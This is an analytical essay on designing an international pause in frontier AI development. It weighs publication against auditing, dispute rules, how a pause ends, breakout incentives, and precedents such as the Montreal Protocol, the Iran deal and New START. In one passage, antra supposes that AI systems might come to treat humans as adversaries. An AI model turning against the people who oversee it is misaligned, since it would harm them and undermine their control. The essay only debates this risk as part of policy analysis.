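| Policy | Share of capability progress that leaks to secret projects | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors read everything and publish agreed reports | 24% | 40% |
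| Isolated auditors give only a periodic yes or no | 7% | 0% |

Publishing AI methods suits a deal that tracks chips closely, because a cheat with few chips can't do much with the methods it reads. Publication is much more dangerous if someone finds a way to build superintelligence with very little compute. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict research to vetted people, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if one of those laboratories discovered such a method. Both governments would know it, and each could run it in secret. The first commenter agreed that this would still be very bad, but thought it better than letting the whole world have the method.

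### Settling disputes

The critic who asked whether Plan A meant regular Cuban Missile Crises was objecting to its lack of a formal procedure for settling ordinary disagreements about which research to ban. Its scenario leaves these to a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power. He argues that agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for trade. He doubts that the omission is accidental, because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote. Plan A is open to a better scheme but still holds that its own would improve on the present race.

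In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo instead compares the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when their staffs were constantly in touch. He contrasts this with a set of rules that each side signs and then carries out alone. Constant contact between staffs could settle many technical questions before they reached a president. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and they fell out soon after defeating it.

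Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why approving new AI systems is harder between countries than within one. A national regulator can read a company's secrets because it doesn't compete with the company. An international body would have no neutral staff. If some of its inspectors came from China, American officials would assume that everything those inspectors read went to Beijing, and from there to any secret project. The leading country might therefore have to give up its lead in algorithms to get its next system approved.

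The rule that applies while a dispute is unresolved also matters. Either government can prolong the pause if a new method stays banned until both approve it, and either can race ahead if the method is allowed until both object. The ban is the safer default, but it gives the more optimistic government a reason to leave. Setting a deadline for objections and requiring governments to publish the evidence for them would at least make it harder to stall without a reason.

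### How the pause ends

The parties could agree to end the pause on a fixed date, to end it once AI passes a safety test, or to set no end. In the breakout example, these terms give very different reasons to wait. Suppose a race after a fixed date would be worth nothing, because the danger would cancel out the chance of winning. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence shared by both countries would be worth 100 to each, half as much as winning alone.

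| How the pause ends | Breaking it pays above this chance of success, ten years before the end | Two years before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, followed by a race | 4% | 1% |
| Safety test, followed by a shared superintelligence | 34% | 46% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |

If a pause ends on a fixed date and a race follows, the temptation to break it grows as the date approaches because there is less left to lose. Ending the pause with a safety test has the opposite effect if each government believes the other will accept the result and share the prize. If a government saw only a 10% chance of this ten years from now, and otherwise expected the pause to continue forever, its threshold would be 12% instead of 34%.

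antra, a pseudonymous contributor to the research group Anima Labs, thinks this lack of faith would be justified. In a 2026 exchange published as *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra argues that politics would make ending a pause "virtually impossible", and that rational parties would foresee this. A commenter replied that people would want to end the pause once they had real reason to trust the AI. Plan A and MIRI's treaty both tie the end to safety, and both would let the pause continue for as long as that takes, so this disagreement affects them both.

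Carlsmith warns against setting too high a safety standard for ending a pause. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least some amount between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years but perhaps not for decades. A rule that required formal proof of safety could prolong the pause long after waiting was no longer worthwhile.

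He would rather have the parties approve AI development one level at a time, with the restraints still in force at each new level. This seems the most promising kind of safety test, because the parties would see regular evidence that the pause could loosen. A government that lost an argument would also be denied only one level, not all further AI development. But each new level would shorten the breakout time for any party that then left.

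### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut the production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its trade rules made it costly to stay out. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of those countries' refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Once the largest markets had joined, a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers.

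The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped pay for their switch to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined that year and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to set up the fund. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. If members fail to reach consensus on speeding up the cuts in these chemicals, they can decide by a vote, and the decision binds those who voted against it.

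The treaty has survived cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions were falling again by 2019.

A pause could use trade rules like the Montreal Protocol's, because so few companies make advanced chips. MIRI's draft treaty would stop exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join. This might persuade most countries to join, but it would do much less to keep the United States and China in, since they would be running the trade rules. Breaking the Montreal Protocol was also less tempting, because nobody could dominate the world by secretly making CFCs, and companies such as DuPont could make money from substitutes. The protocol is good evidence that rewards can persuade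 countries to join a treaty, but weak evidence that rewards would outweigh what a country might gain from superintelligence.

### The Iran deal and New START

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, which lengthened the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He cited Israeli documents about Iran's earlier weapons research, and complained that the deal ignored missiles and that its main limits would expire. The United States restored its sanctions, and Iran kept to the limits for about another year before openly exceeding them step by step.

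Under the Iran nuclear deal, if a party complained that Iran was cheating and talks failed, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. The deal gave Iran no comparable protection if the United States left, which it did without using this procedure. European governments used it in 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September, more than seven years after the American withdrawal.

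New START, which took effect in 2011, gave the United States and Russia until February 2018 to get down to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia later refused to resume them. Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission in November 2022 and suspended its participation three months later, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the cap. The United States complained mainly about the refused inspections and missing data, not a large hidden arsenal. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the only extension it allowed. According to the Quincy Institute, agreements that limited existing arsenals have ended "with no replacements in sight".

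The Iran deal ended because a new US president opposed it, and New START expired during a war that had little to do with its terms. Neither ended because someone discovered a secret breakout. Both also set dates when their limits would expire. Critics of the Iran deal used those dates as an argument for leaving, and New START could continue only if two hostile governments agreed on a new treaty. A pause that continued until someone ended it would be safer than one that needed renewal, and the parties could still set fixed dates for reviews.

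*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. The author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at only about 20%. If the 50% referred only to collapse, and the yearly risk were constant, only one pause in eight would last 30 years. The fear that a deal will fail for political reasons can also give an honest party a reason to break it. In the breakout example, if collapse left each side with nothing, a government that trusted its rival never to cheat would break the pause at a 4.4% chance of success instead of 10%.

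### Whether a few years would be worth having

Carlsmith wants governments to begin "building the brakes" now, so that they can stop or slow AI later if the evidence shows they must. Some of this work would be technical, such as developing ways to monitor what chips are doing. Governments should find this preparation easier to agree on than an immediate stop, because they can support it while doubting the danger. He adds that assuming a rival will never cooperate can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, which fits the trust game described earlier.

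Carlsmith doubts that a pause would hold for decades. He cites one estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. If a leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would match it in a little over two years at that rate, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow these efficiency gains, although AI systems that did research could speed them up. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

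antra expects a pause on training new AI systems to last at most three or four years before someone defects, which is not far from Carlsmith's estimate. But antra thinks the attempt would do harm. The reward for defecting would be enormous, and AI is useful even in secret, whereas a weapon of mass destruction is of little use unless others know about it. Threatening to regulate chips would scatter them onto the black market. Talented people who now see no hope of catching up with the leading companies would start looking for cheaper methods. The AI systems themselves might come to treat humans as adversaries. antra offered the three or four years as a judgement, in a conversation that the interviewer calls casual and not especially rigorous.

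Commenters on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* challenged several of these points. One said that nobody could hide a data centre that used several gigawatts. antra answered that research on new methods would need only "many megawatts", which a project could conceal. That is close to the smallest site satellites can find, about ten megawatts, so whether a project could stay hidden depends on exactly how much power it used. Another commenter asked why a pause would make cheaper methods more profitable, when companies already have every reason to look for them. But a pause would also stop the leading companies from outspending anyone who found one.

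antra also says that a single one of these objections is enough to sink a pause, and that even an optimist should expect a 50% chance of bad regulation, which could permanently damage the prospects for alignment. A commenter replied that the risks are not independent, because governments serious enough to agree on a pause would probably also enforce it better. Part of the dispute is about values. antra places positive value on futures in which life and many kinds of mind survive even if humans lose power, and so has less reason to pay for time to keep humans in control.

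The interviewer supported a pause at first and came away warier of one, but still wants experts to draft detailed laws, possibly including a pause, so that they are ready for the next serious incident. Carlsmith gives similar advice. Governments that waited until after such an incident would already be afraid of each other when they negotiated how to divide power, how to settle disputes and under what conditions to end the pause.
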